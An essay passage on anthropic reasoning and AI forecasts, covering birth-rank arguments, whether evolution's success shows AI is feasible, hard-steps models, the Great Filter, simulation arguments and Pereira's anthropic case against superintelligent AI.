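Suppose that AI kills everyone in either 2040 or 2100. At 132 million births a year, the later date adds about 8 billion people, all of whom live during the perils. With Mogensen's round figures, the important people are 10 billion out of 100 billion if AI arrives in 2040 and 18 billion out of 108 billion if it arrives in 2100. A random person is more likely to be important in the second case, so your being important favours the later date by about 5 to 3. But you also know your birth rank, and any particular rank is 8 per cent more likely if the total is 100 billion than if it is 108 billion. Once you take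 your rank into account, your importance adds no further evidence, and the earlier date is slightly favoured, though this preference also disappears if you accept SIA.

MacAskill says that anyone who finds it hard to believe that we live at the most influential time has to reject the story in which superintelligence arrives soon and settles everything. But that story requires AI to arrive this century, AI to fix the course of the future permanently, and people today to be able to affect how that goes. Rejecting any one of these is enough to reject the story, and only the first is about timing. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued at length that this could be the most important century, makes a similar point in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. He says his picture of what AI will do could still be right even if something more remarkable happens 5 billion years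 from now.

Some made-up numbers show how little a forecast might change. Suppose you give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did. If it arrives, you think there is an even chance that it settles the future for good, and if it does that, an even chance that people today can influence the result. The probability that all three happen is then 20 per cent. If MacAskill convinces you completely, you drop that 20 per cent to zero. AGI still arrives this century in 60 of the remaining 80 percentage points, so your probability that it arrives falls only from 80 per cent to 75.

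## What human evolution says about how hard AI is

The arguments about birth ranks, years of research and important centuries all start from where a person stands in history. Anthropic reasoning also affects AI forecasts through the question of how hard it is to make an intelligent being. Evolution made human brains without planning or understanding anything. Engineers can do both, so perhaps they can make something comparable before long. But if evolution had failed to produce people, nobody would have been around to observe the failure, so its success may be a poor guide to the difficulty.

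### If evolution could do it

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if something exists in nature, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly difficult. He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. With enough power, even a shingle will fly. Moravec thought the computers of his day were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

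The ten-year forecast was based on a comparison of how fast eyes and computers process images and on the pace of progress in electronics, not on evolution. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reader's notes, objected that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas researchers then had. Nobody built a human-level machine in the 1980s. Evolution's success may show that a working design exists, but we can't infer from it when people will find one.

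The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more cautiously in *The Singularity* (2010). His version has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, then we can do it before long, by which he meant within centuries. He thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers recognised that evolution might have needed enormous luck, so he suggested changing the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". But someone who suspects luck will then reject the first premise instead of the second, so the change clarifies the disagreement without settling it.

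Carl Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* give a reason to expect engineers to do better than evolution. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation, because people can use theory and look ahead. The difficulty of evolving intelligence should therefore be an upper limit on the difficulty of building it. To use that limit, we need to know how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

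### A result every civilisation would see

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities, which they call Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and this happens on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs such extraordinary luck that it produces human-level brains on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, so we would see this however lucky our ancestors were.

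Shulman contrasts the evolution of intelligence with that of sonar, which bats use to find their way in the dark. Sonar's appearance on Earth is evidence about how hard it is to evolve, because people could easily have evolved on a planet without it. Suppose sonar exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets that have observers like us, and you initially think these are equally likely. Finding bats with sonar makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Finding people gives no similar evidence about intelligence, because nobody would have been there to notice if people had not evolved. It would therefore be naive for an engineer to conclude that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to evolve just because both appeared on Earth.

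The observable universe has very roughly 10²³ stars. Even if every one of them had a living planet, and each planet had a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing a civilisation, the chance of a civilisation arising anywhere would be about one in 10⁹⁷⁷. In a universe of that size, the existence of anybody at all would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. Selection hides odds that long only if the universe is big enough for someone to evolve anyway, or if you take the existence of observers for granted.

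This doesn't rescue the evolutionary argument. The universe may well be infinite, and even much less extreme odds would undermine it. If one living planet in 10²⁰ produced a civilisation, 10²³ living planets would still produce about a thousand, and each would be tempted to conclude that intelligence is easy to produce. Yet an engineer copying evolution would have to repeat the whole process about 10²⁰ times to expect one success.

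### Betting on easy evolution

If intelligence is easy to evolve, there should be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people in our position as if it is hard. Under SIA, someone who starts out undecided should therefore consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard intelligence.

Almost no evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that biologists find evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. The odds for easy evolution are then still 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1, and a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on it. This is the same confidence as in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, applied to biology instead of physics.

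However, SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it supports easy evolution only up to a point. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually took 100 million years, there would be plenty of civilisations, but few would appear as late as ours. We also see no sign of aliens. If civilisations were very common and tended to spread, one of them would probably have reached Earth before people evolved, or at least become visible to us. So at first sight SIA favours a middling difficulty, at which intelligence takes several billion years and appears on a good share of planets with life.

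That would be easy enough to support Moravec's and Chalmers's arguments. But this inference relies on SIA, which is disputed, and it draws a conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Reasoning with SSA requires more attention to the evidence.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

If the reference class is civilisations, SSA makes the fact that we evolved uninformative about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Every member of the class evolved, however hard it was. Facts about the history of life that a civilisation needn't have observed can still be informative. For example, our existence required one line of descent that led to people, but not clever animals on other branches.

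The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl repeatedly and retreats to its lair, then returns, pulls the cork and eats the lobster. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago. Moravec says that elephants wearing bells have stuffed the bells with mud to steal bananas at night.

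Recent brain research supports the idea that birds evolved intelligence separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that complex neural circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, one of the studies compared cell types across species and found that birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons that vertebrates share, while the excitatory neurons that carry information in the pallium, part of the forebrain, evolved in their own way. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the bird brain is the only living alternative to the primate design with a similar number of neurons.

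If octopuses and crows evolved learning, memory or tool use separately, it becomes much less plausible that one of these was the step that needed extraordinary luck. The total probability that intelligence is hard should therefore fall.

It shouldn't fall to zero. The animals may be clever in a way that doesn't lead any further. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. Different branches may also have inherited the same lucky step from a common ancestor. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) notes that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which makes them look easy to evolve. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these eyes use proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. If opsins were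 the difficult part, the 40 origins are much weaker evidence that eyes evolve easily. Nervous systems, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once, so neurons could also have been a lucky step that later animals inherited.

Humans are the only living species to have advanced from crow-like to human-like intelligence, but this may not mean that the step is hard. Humans took the role of dominant tool-user and probably helped to drive their nearest rivals to extinction. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, with the winners "pulling up the ladder" behind them. If the first species to reach this level normally does the same, most civilisations will find no other living species as intelligent as themselves, even where intelligence evolves easily.

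Shulman thinks the evidence from animals leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be one very hard step between clever animals and humans, or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good brain design that all its descendants inherited. Only the last two would be a concern for AI engineers, and the third would be less of a concern if engineers can copy the design from living brains.

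### Picking locks against the clock

Brandon Carter, the physicist behind the doomsday argument, used the timing of humans' appearance on Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. The time evolution needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to how long a planet stays habitable, so Carter thought it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should have appeared early in the Earth's history. If it typically needed much more, very few planets would produce intelligence, and those that did would tend to produce it late, as Earth did. He concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than planets stay habitable.

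The economist Robin Hanson explained the statistics with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another, and you hear only about the people who succeed. Even if one of the locks would normally take a million years to open, the people who succeeded opened it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because anyone who took too long ran out of time. The average would be about the same for a lock that normally takes ten hours. So once a step is hard enough, you can learn almost nothing about its difficulty from how long it took.

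The times do tell you something about how *many* hard steps there were. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Given that all the steps succeeded in time, they fall like points that someone has scattered at random over the period and then put in order. The chance that every one of n points lands in the first 80 per cent of the period is

P(intelligence this early | n hard steps) = 0.8ⁿ

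The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, so we are roughly 80 per cent of the way from the Earth's formation to that point.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | One in 5 billion |

A history with seven hard steps is possible, but one with a hundred is not. (Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years. We would then be 45 per cent of the way through, and even three steps would finish this early only 9 per cent of the time.)

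Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, refines the estimate. On average, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal parts, so humans appearing 80 per cent of the way through fits four steps best. But some steps had delayed effects. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells existed for more than a billion years before large animals. After allowing for 1.5 billion years of such delays, Watson finds that two or three steps fit best. One of these is the appearance of humans, and the others are probably oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

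AI engineers don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell, so the hard steps that matter to them are the recent ones, and there can't be many of those. Suppose there were four hard steps and the evolution of humans was the last. The other three could have come at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that one of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 6/4,500, or 0.4 per cent. Shulman concludes that there might be little warning between mouse- or chimp-level AI and human-level AI.

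Still, one hard step is enough to undermine the evolutionary argument. The timing limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each was, so a single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the Earth's history as well as one with a chance of one in 100. The method can also miss obstacles that cause no delay. If nervous systems evolve quickly but nearly always in a form that can't support high intelligence, most planets will get stuck with a poor design, and the few that avoid this will show no unusual delay.

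Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that people may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to develop the conditions that complex life needs, such as enough oxygen. A step may also look unique because its other examples died out. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of themselves. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them.

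If Mills and colleagues are right, our late arrival isn't evidence that we were lucky, and the evolutionary argument gets stronger, but they don't claim to have refuted the older model. Watson suggests looking for oxygen together with gases such as methane in the air of distant planets. This combination should be very rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, and common if there are no hard steps. We could learn a good deal from such a search about how hard it is for photosynthesis to evolve, but much less about how hard it is for brains to evolve.

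### Does an empty sky count against AI?

A civilisation could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years even with slow ships, and the galaxy is about 100 times older than that. Yet we see no trace of other civilisations. Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever stops nearly all lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across space. The filter may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or ahead of us.

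Katja Grace applies SIA to this question in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. Suppose we build an AI that reshapes everything within reach. Then our planet will have passed the entire filter, so everything that makes this outcome so rare must lie in our past. Civilisations at our stage must then be extremely rare, which SIA counts against.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. In one possible world, ours is the only civilisation at this stage in our part of the universe, and its AI will spread to the stars. In another, 100 million civilisations reach this stage, but something always stops them from spreading. SIA multiplies the odds of the second world relative to the first by 100 million. If you started out thinking the first world was a million times as likely as the second, you would end up thinking the second was 100 times as likely as the first.

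In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace finds that three anthropic principles imply a greater risk of human extinction than we would otherwise think, although SSA gives different results under some assumptions. AI is a poor candidate for the cause unless it stays on its home planet after killing everyone, because an AI that spread through space would be visible from far away.

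So Grace's argument counts only against AI that spreads across space, not against AI that automates every job on Earth next year, unless you think such an AI would inevitably spread too. It also doesn't address when AI will arrive. The filter may be weaker than it looks. Mills and colleagues say that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence because they have searched so little of the sky, though this doesn't explain why no aliens have come here.

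### If the year is not really 2026

The possibility that we are simulated also complicates this use of SIA. In 2003 Bostrom pointed out that an advanced civilisation might be able to run huge numbers of computer simulations of people like us. If simulated people can be conscious, they might greatly outnumber the unsimulated people who have the same experiences. In that case, we are probably in a simulation, unless such simulations are rare.

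In the world where a single civilisation spreads to the stars, that civilisation might later use a small part of its resources to simulate a trillion civilisations at our stage. That world would then contain about a trillion civilisations with our evidence, compared with 100 million in the world where nobody spreads. SIA would therefore favour the first world by 10,000 to 1. Even someone who initially thought it a thousand times less likely than the second would end up favouring it by ten to one.

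Shulman and Bostrom say that the simulation argument arguably overrides Grace's argument, because a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could create far more simulated people in our situation than ordinary planets could support real ones. Someone would have to build the computers that run these simulations, so the simulation argument also supports the claim that advanced AI is possible.

If we are in a simulation, our calendars record only the simulated history, and the takeoff that seems to lie ahead of us would already have happened in the world that runs the simulation. Carlsmith says that SIA, SSA and simulation arguments all cast doubt on the belief that we live very early in the history of a civilisation that will one day fill the universe.

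A forecaster can't dismiss this just because she knows what year it is. Simulated people in an apparent 2026, unlike Romans, have the same evidence as she does. If she accepts that they exist, even Elga's narrow principle implies that she should consider herself equally likely to be any of them. How confident she should be that they exist depends on whether she uses SSA or SIA. Under SIA, a small initial probability of vast numbers of simulations becomes near-certainty, but SSA doesn't raise it in this way.

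None of this restores the prospect of our own civilisation reaching the stars. If we assume that we aren't simulated, we no longer count the simulated people, and Grace's figure of 100 million to 1 applies again. If we are simulated, our civilisation may still never reach the stars, because simulating a populated galaxy takes far more computing power than simulating one planet, and whoever runs the simulation may stop it before then.

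The possibility that we live in a simulation has little effect on ordinary forecasting. Shulman and Bostrom note that most everyday beliefs would remain essentially accurate in a simulation. Computers would still get faster and models would still improve at the rates we measure, so someone forecasting what she will see in 2030 should look at the same trends. The exception is that the simulation might end, and the argument gives us no way to predict when.

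### How much computing did evolution do?

The evolutionary argument also has a version with numbers. Instead of hoping that engineers will be cleverer than evolution, you could run evolution on a computer and select the programs that behave most intelligently. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost from the number of neurons involved:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵.
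2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.
3. Simulating one neuron for one second takes anywhere from about one operation, in models that simplify whole groups of neurons, to about 10¹⁰ in very detailed ones.

They conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. (The figures they list give about 10³⁴ at the lower end.) A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

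In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, even the lower figure was a century away. But evolution is wasteful, and an engineer could avoid much of the waste. Some selection goes toward defenses against parasites, mutations that always kill keep occurring, and big brains are often selected against because they use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether avoiding all this would cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, so they doubted that the argument works in this form.

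Later forecasters used evolution as an upper bound instead. A 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computation needed to train transformative AI with several quantities from biology. The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was the figure for animals' nervous systems that Davidson also used. The idea is that AI should need no more than this, because researchers can surely search at least as well as blind evolution.

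The selection effect weakens the bound because 10⁴¹ operations covers evolution on only one planet, and intelligence did evolve there. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists criticisms of Cotra's figure, including Ege Erdil's that anthropic effects could raise it by up to a factor of a million. It would rise that much if intelligence evolved on about one planet in a million. If it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound would be 10¹⁰⁴¹ operations, too high to be useful.

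If training compute has grown fivefold a year since GPT-3, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 10²⁸ operations. The table compares this figure with the evolutionary estimates.

| Estimate of evolution's computation | Total operations | Multiple of a 2026 training run | Years to reach it at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low | 3 × 10³⁸ | 30 billion | 15 |
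| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 10 trillion | 19 |
| Cotra, with six more factors of ten | 10⁴⁷ | 10 million trillion | 27 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 300 billion trillion | 34 |

The last column isn't a forecast, because training runs have grown so fast partly through increased spending, and nobody can keep increasing spending at that rate for decades. AI companies also aren't trying to match evolution's total.

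### What the models of 2026 add

Today's models already find and prove important mathematical results and complete software tasks that take experts hours. They do this with about a ten-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate, so the upper bound was extremely loose, at least for these abilities. We also don't need an argument from evolution to show that machines can have them.

The evidence from capable AI models also avoids the selection effect, as Shulman's sonar does. Every civilisation finds that its own brains evolved, but its computers might never learn to do mathematics. If workable designs for intelligence were so rare that evolution produced one on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, we should have expected decades of AI research to produce very little. We could have observed that failure, but the research produced capable models instead.

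Intelligence could have been hard to evolve despite the recent progress in AI. Language models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which evolution took billions of years to make possible, while evolution itself started with no examples of intelligence. Even if brains almost never evolve, creatures that have them could quickly build machines that imitate them. A forecaster needs to know only how long that takes once brains exist.

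The evolutionary argument is still somewhat useful for abilities that models lack. Moravec observed in the 1970s that computers had the most trouble with what people find most natural, such as seeing, hearing and common sense. Many animals can see, find their way around and handle objects, and some of these skills evolved separately on several branches of the evolutionary tree. Evolution provides fairly good evidence about such skills, because we would have existed whether or not other lineages, such as octopuses, had evolved them. The evidence is weakest for advanced mathematics, which only people could do before AI, and the performance of models is now better evidence of how hard that is for AI.

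## Why we find ourselves human and not artificial

The doomsday argument is usually applied only to humans. If machines can be conscious too, the same reasoning seems to count against any future in which they greatly outnumber us, because a random conscious being in such a future would almost certainly be a machine, whereas you are human. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) concludes that we will probably never build superintelligent AI.

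### Why you are not an insect

Pereira begins by pointing out that people are a tiny minority of the animals on Earth and that many of the others are probably conscious. If you are a random sample of conscious beings, it is surprising that you aren't a mouse or an insect. It is still surprising if you sample observer-moments instead of whole lives, because the other animals have far more of those too.

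Pereira's solution is to weight each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it, so a random piece of experience is more likely to belong to a human than to a mouse. He compares this with the surface of the Earth, where a random point is probably in water even though there are more countries than oceans. To measure the size of a mind, he suggests something like Φ, which integrated information theory uses to measure how much consciousness a system has.

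Pereira admits that nobody knows whether this makes humans typical, and neuron counts suggest that it doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the insects alive today have about 10²⁴ neurons between them. Eight billion people with 86 billion neurons each have about 7 × 10²⁰, so a random neuron is over a thousand times more likely to be in an insect. If the size of a mind grew with the square of its neuron count, people would outweigh today's insects by about 600 to 1. But Pereira's reference class covers all of time, and insects have existed for some 400 million years, so they would still far outweigh people. Unless insects aren't conscious, the weighting would have to be even steeper to make humans typical, and a steeper weighting would make a superintelligence outweigh us by more.

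By superintelligent AI, Pereira means what Chalmers called AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- If anyone creates one such AI, people or other AIs will create many more.
- If there are many, most conscious experience, weighted by size of mind, will be theirs.
- You are probably a fairly typical sample of experience, so most experience probably isn't theirs.

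He concludes that we will probably not create even one such AI, since a single AI that kept growing could account for most experience just as well as many could. The argument doesn't show what will stop us. We might destroy ourselves first, or creating one might be harder than people think.

If the universe contains many civilisations like ours, the argument limits how often they build superintelligences. Ours could still be an exception, because one more superintelligence would hardly change the total.

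Pereira thinks the argument also makes human-level AI less likely, but only indirectly. In the same way, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely that the road is at least 10 miles long. He says the chance of human-level AI could still be over 50 per cent.

### The calculation without weights

Suppose that 10¹¹ humans will live whatever happens. In one future there are no conscious AIs, and in the other there are 10¹⁵. You start out thinking these futures are equally likely. Under SSA, with humans and AIs in the reference class,

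P(you are human | AI future) = 10¹¹ ÷ (10¹¹ + 10¹⁵) ≈ 1/10,000

You would certainly be human in the other future, so learning that you are human favours it by about 10,000 to 1. The table shows how the answer changes with the rule and with the weight given to an AI's mind.

| Rule | Probability of the AI future |
|---|---|
| SSA, humans and AIs count equally | 0.01% |
| SSA, each AI counts as much as 1,000 humans | 0.00001% |
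| SSA, each AI counts as much as 1/10,000 of a human | 33% |
| SSA, only humans count | 50% |
| SSA and SIA, humans and AIs count equally | 50% |

SIA cancels the shift, as it does in the doomsday argument. So Pereira's conclusion requires SSA without SIA, along with a reference class that includes machines.

That combination has a strange consequence. In *Why Now?*, Stafiniak and Anthropic's AI Claude retell Carlsmith's case of a boulder rolling towards a puppy. You can't reach the puppy, but you have a button that creates a trillion people, and you firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. Under SSA, you should expect the boulder to swerve, because otherwise you would be one of the very few people who lived before the trillion. An AI company could apparently do the same to a coin toss by resolving to run 10¹⁵ conscious AIs unless the coin landed heads.

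### What else would explain it

Even under SSA, the fact that you are human doesn't show that nobody will build superintelligent AI. It counts only against futures in which conscious AIs are numerous, and there are other ways to avoid those. Suppose you start with four equally likely futures, each with 10¹¹ humans:

| Future | Conscious AIs | Before | After learning that you are human |
|---|---|---|---|
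| No superintelligent AI | None | 25% | 33.4% |
| Superintelligent AI, relatively few minds | 10⁹ | 25% | 33.1% |
| Superintelligent AI, never conscious | None | 25% | 33.4% |
| Superintelligent AI, numerous and conscious | 10¹⁵ | 25% | 0.003% |

The last future is almost ruled out, but the probability of superintelligent AI falls only from 75 to 67 per cent. It would fall much further if you had been sure from the start that superintelligent AIs would be both numerous and conscious.

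The LessWrong post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* favours the explanation that, if people build transformative AI and lose control of it, whatever fills the universe afterwards is probably not conscious in the relevant way. The author puts little weight on this and suspects that anthropic reasoning is a bad way to predict a civilisation's future from inside it, since prehistoric people could have used it to conclude that modern civilisation was unlikely.

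A commenter tests the argument by imagining two universes. In each, 10¹¹ humans build an AI that kills them. In one, the AI becomes 10⁵⁰ conscious minds, and in the other it is never conscious. A human who uses SSA will conclude, at odds of 10³⁹ to 1, that she lives in the universe where the AI is never conscious. Yet if both universes exist, half of the humans who reason this way are wrong. Another reader replies that if observers can't tell whether they are humans or AIs, only about one in 10³⁹ is wrong. But humans can tell that they aren't AIs, so a forecaster should care about the success rate among humans, which is 50 per cent.

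None of these explanations tells us when conscious AIs will appear. Suppose you are sure that 10¹⁵ of them will exist, but not whether they will start to appear in 2030 or 2130. About 13 billion more people are born in the second case, so being human favours it by about 11 per cent. But you also know your birth rank, and the chance of having any particular rank is about one in 10¹⁵ in both cases, so the preference for the later date disappears.

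### Humans and Jovians

All of these calculations treat "I am human" as something you might have found to be false. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to this step. In their example, one theory predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us, and another predicts that nobody lives there. They argue that we shouldn't reject the first theory just because it would make humans unusual.

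Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, supposes that there is an even chance of life on Jupiter, and that if it exists there are now 10¹² Jovians. If the Jovians exist, fewer than 1 per cent of the intelligent beings in the solar system are human. Under SSA, you should therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that Jupiter is lifeless, without looking at it.

Hartle and Srednicki think this is absurd. They argue that we know how many humans there are and have no data on Jovians, so a theory should get credit for predicting the right number of humans, whatever it predicts about Jupiter. Penalising the theory that predicts Jovians would be right if someone had picked one intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and got a human, but nobody did. If noticing that you are human were such a draw, Hartle and Srednicki could count themselves as two draws and square the penalty,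 which is plainly wrong. They call the mistake of treating it as a draw the "selection fallacy".

The same objection applies to Pereira's argument, with future machines in place of Jovians. In both of the futures he considers, people are alive in 2026, and a person who looks in the mirror sees a human. On Hartle and Srednicki's view, that observation therefore doesn't make either future more probable.

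### How much typicality does science need?

Other physicists replied that without some assumption that we are typical, nobody could test a theory of a very large universe. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, describe an experiment that measures the spin of an electron. Suppose one theory gives "up" a probability of one in a million, and a rival gives "down" the same probability. If you get "up", that would normally be almost enough to refute the first theory.

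But suppose a billion laboratories across the universe run the same experiment. Even if the first theory is true, about a thousand of them will get "up". If your evidence is only that *somebody* got this result, you have learned almost nothing, because it was nearly certain under both theories. Bousso and colleagues say that this reasoning "would put an end to experimental science". It would also mean that building a second laboratory made the first one's results less conclusive.

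*Typicality Defended* (Page 2007) makes a similar point. Suppose that observers in one region see one thing, and observers in 999 other regions see another. Both observations certainly exist, but you can make only one, so your probabilities for the two should add up to 1. If nothing else distinguishes the regions, the rare observation should get a probability of one in a thousand. Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that nobody selected us at random, but thinks we should calculate as if someone had. He also agrees that we can still believe a theory that makes us unusual if we had good enough reasons to believe it beforehand.

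Bousso and colleagues are right about the laboratories, but their experiment requires a much weaker typicality assumption than Pereira's argument does. They treat your laboratory as a random one among those running the same experiment. Until the results come in, the people in these laboratories could have the same evidence, so even Elga's restricted principle could apply to them. But no human has ever had the same evidence as the AIs of the distant future and then learned that they were human. You can therefore accept all the typicality that experimental physics requires and still leave future AIs out of your reference class.

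Srednicki and Hartle later accepted that physicists need some assumption about which observers they might be. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they argue that we test a theory combined with such an assumption. Typicality is one option, and other assumptions can do better.

This changes the result for AI. Suppose you give even odds to the two futures in the first calculation, and also to two assumptions, that you are a random human or that you are a random member of all humans and AIs. Only the combination of the AI future and the second assumption makes it unlikely that you would be human. Finding that you are human nearly rules out that combination and leaves the other three at about a third each. The probability of the AI future therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent, rather than to 0.01 per cent, because being human is also evidence against the second assumption.

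Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, objects that such assumptions aren't hypotheses that can be true or false. In an example from Bostrom, a dungeon has 90 blue cells and 10 red ones. A prisoner who doesn't know the colour of her cell should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue. When she finds out that it is blue, she should rule out the red cells, rather than take this as support for the assumption that she is equally likely to be in any of the hundred cells.

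Friederich's rule is that your reference class should contain exactly the observers you could be, given your background information. If that information includes being human, the class contains no AIs, and the probability of the AI future stays at 50 per cent. You still have to decide what counts as background information. If you exclude the fact that you are human so that you can use it as evidence, the class has to include the AIs.

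Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, suggest that how much of your knowledge to use depends on whether you are explaining or predicting. To explain something you already know, such as a measured constant of nature, you set that knowledge aside and ask how surprising the value is. To predict something new, you use everything you know. Forecasting AI is prediction, which favours the narrow class of observers who share your knowledge. Garriga and Vilenkin also defend treating yourself as typical of any class you belong to until you have evidence to the contrary, and knowing what year it is seems to be such evidence.

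The Jovian example assumes the self-indication assumption (SIA) for the sake of argument. SIA cancels the evidence from being human, so you learn nothing about Jupiter from seeing that you live on Earth.

### Are observers special?

Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that "observer" is a clear enough idea to use in anthropic reasoning. He asks whether a short computer program that prints one of its own variables would count as an observer, or whether two mirrors facing each other would. He sees consciousness as a label that our brains put on physical processes, with no sharp boundary that a theory of probability could use.

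He therefore tries sampling pieces of the physical world instead of observers. Suppose history has ten slots, with humans in the first. In one version the other nine are empty, and in the other they contain AIs. If you are a random observer, you are certain to be human in the first version and have a one-in-ten chance in the second. If you instead see a random slot, the chance of seeing humans is one in ten in both versions, because filling empty slots with AIs doesn't change the number of slots. Pereira's argument depends on those chances being different, so it doesn't work with this kind of sampling.

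Tomasik's rule has a drawback. Suppose two theories predict the same people, but one adds an enormous amount of lifeless space. The rule strongly favours the smaller universe, because humans fill a larger share of it. It even favours a universe that ends in a collapse over one that expands forever, though most cosmologists would want to settle that question by observation.

In February 2015 Tomasik added a section calling most of his earlier reasoning "partly confused". He now thinks that if several computers run the same decision procedure, you should regard yourself as all of them. Then you don't need to divide probabilities among the copies and can just ask what happens if they all make the same choice.

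*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) goes further and argues that observers have no special place in these inferences. Burock retells Leslie's emerald story with green balls in place of people, three in one group and 5,000 in the other. If you have one of the balls and don't know which group it came from, you will guess the larger one for the same reason. Statisticians have methods for such problems and always ask how the sample was obtained.

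Suppose one box contains a single marble and another contains a hundred. If someone tosses a coin to choose a box and then shows you a marble from it, you learn nothing about which box she chose. If she instead picks one marble at random from all 101, it is a hundred times more likely to have come from the box of a hundred. Burock thinks that comparing two possible universes is like the first procedure, because only one of them is real and you were going to find yourself in it either way. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to use SIA to compare possible universes.

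Burock adds that your properties can still be evidence if they could have been different. Suppose God creates one person in a red jacket and, if a coin lands tails, also creates a million people in blue jackets. If you knew only that you would have a jacket, finding that it is red may favour heads. But if you knew all along that it would be red, its colour is no evidence about the coin.

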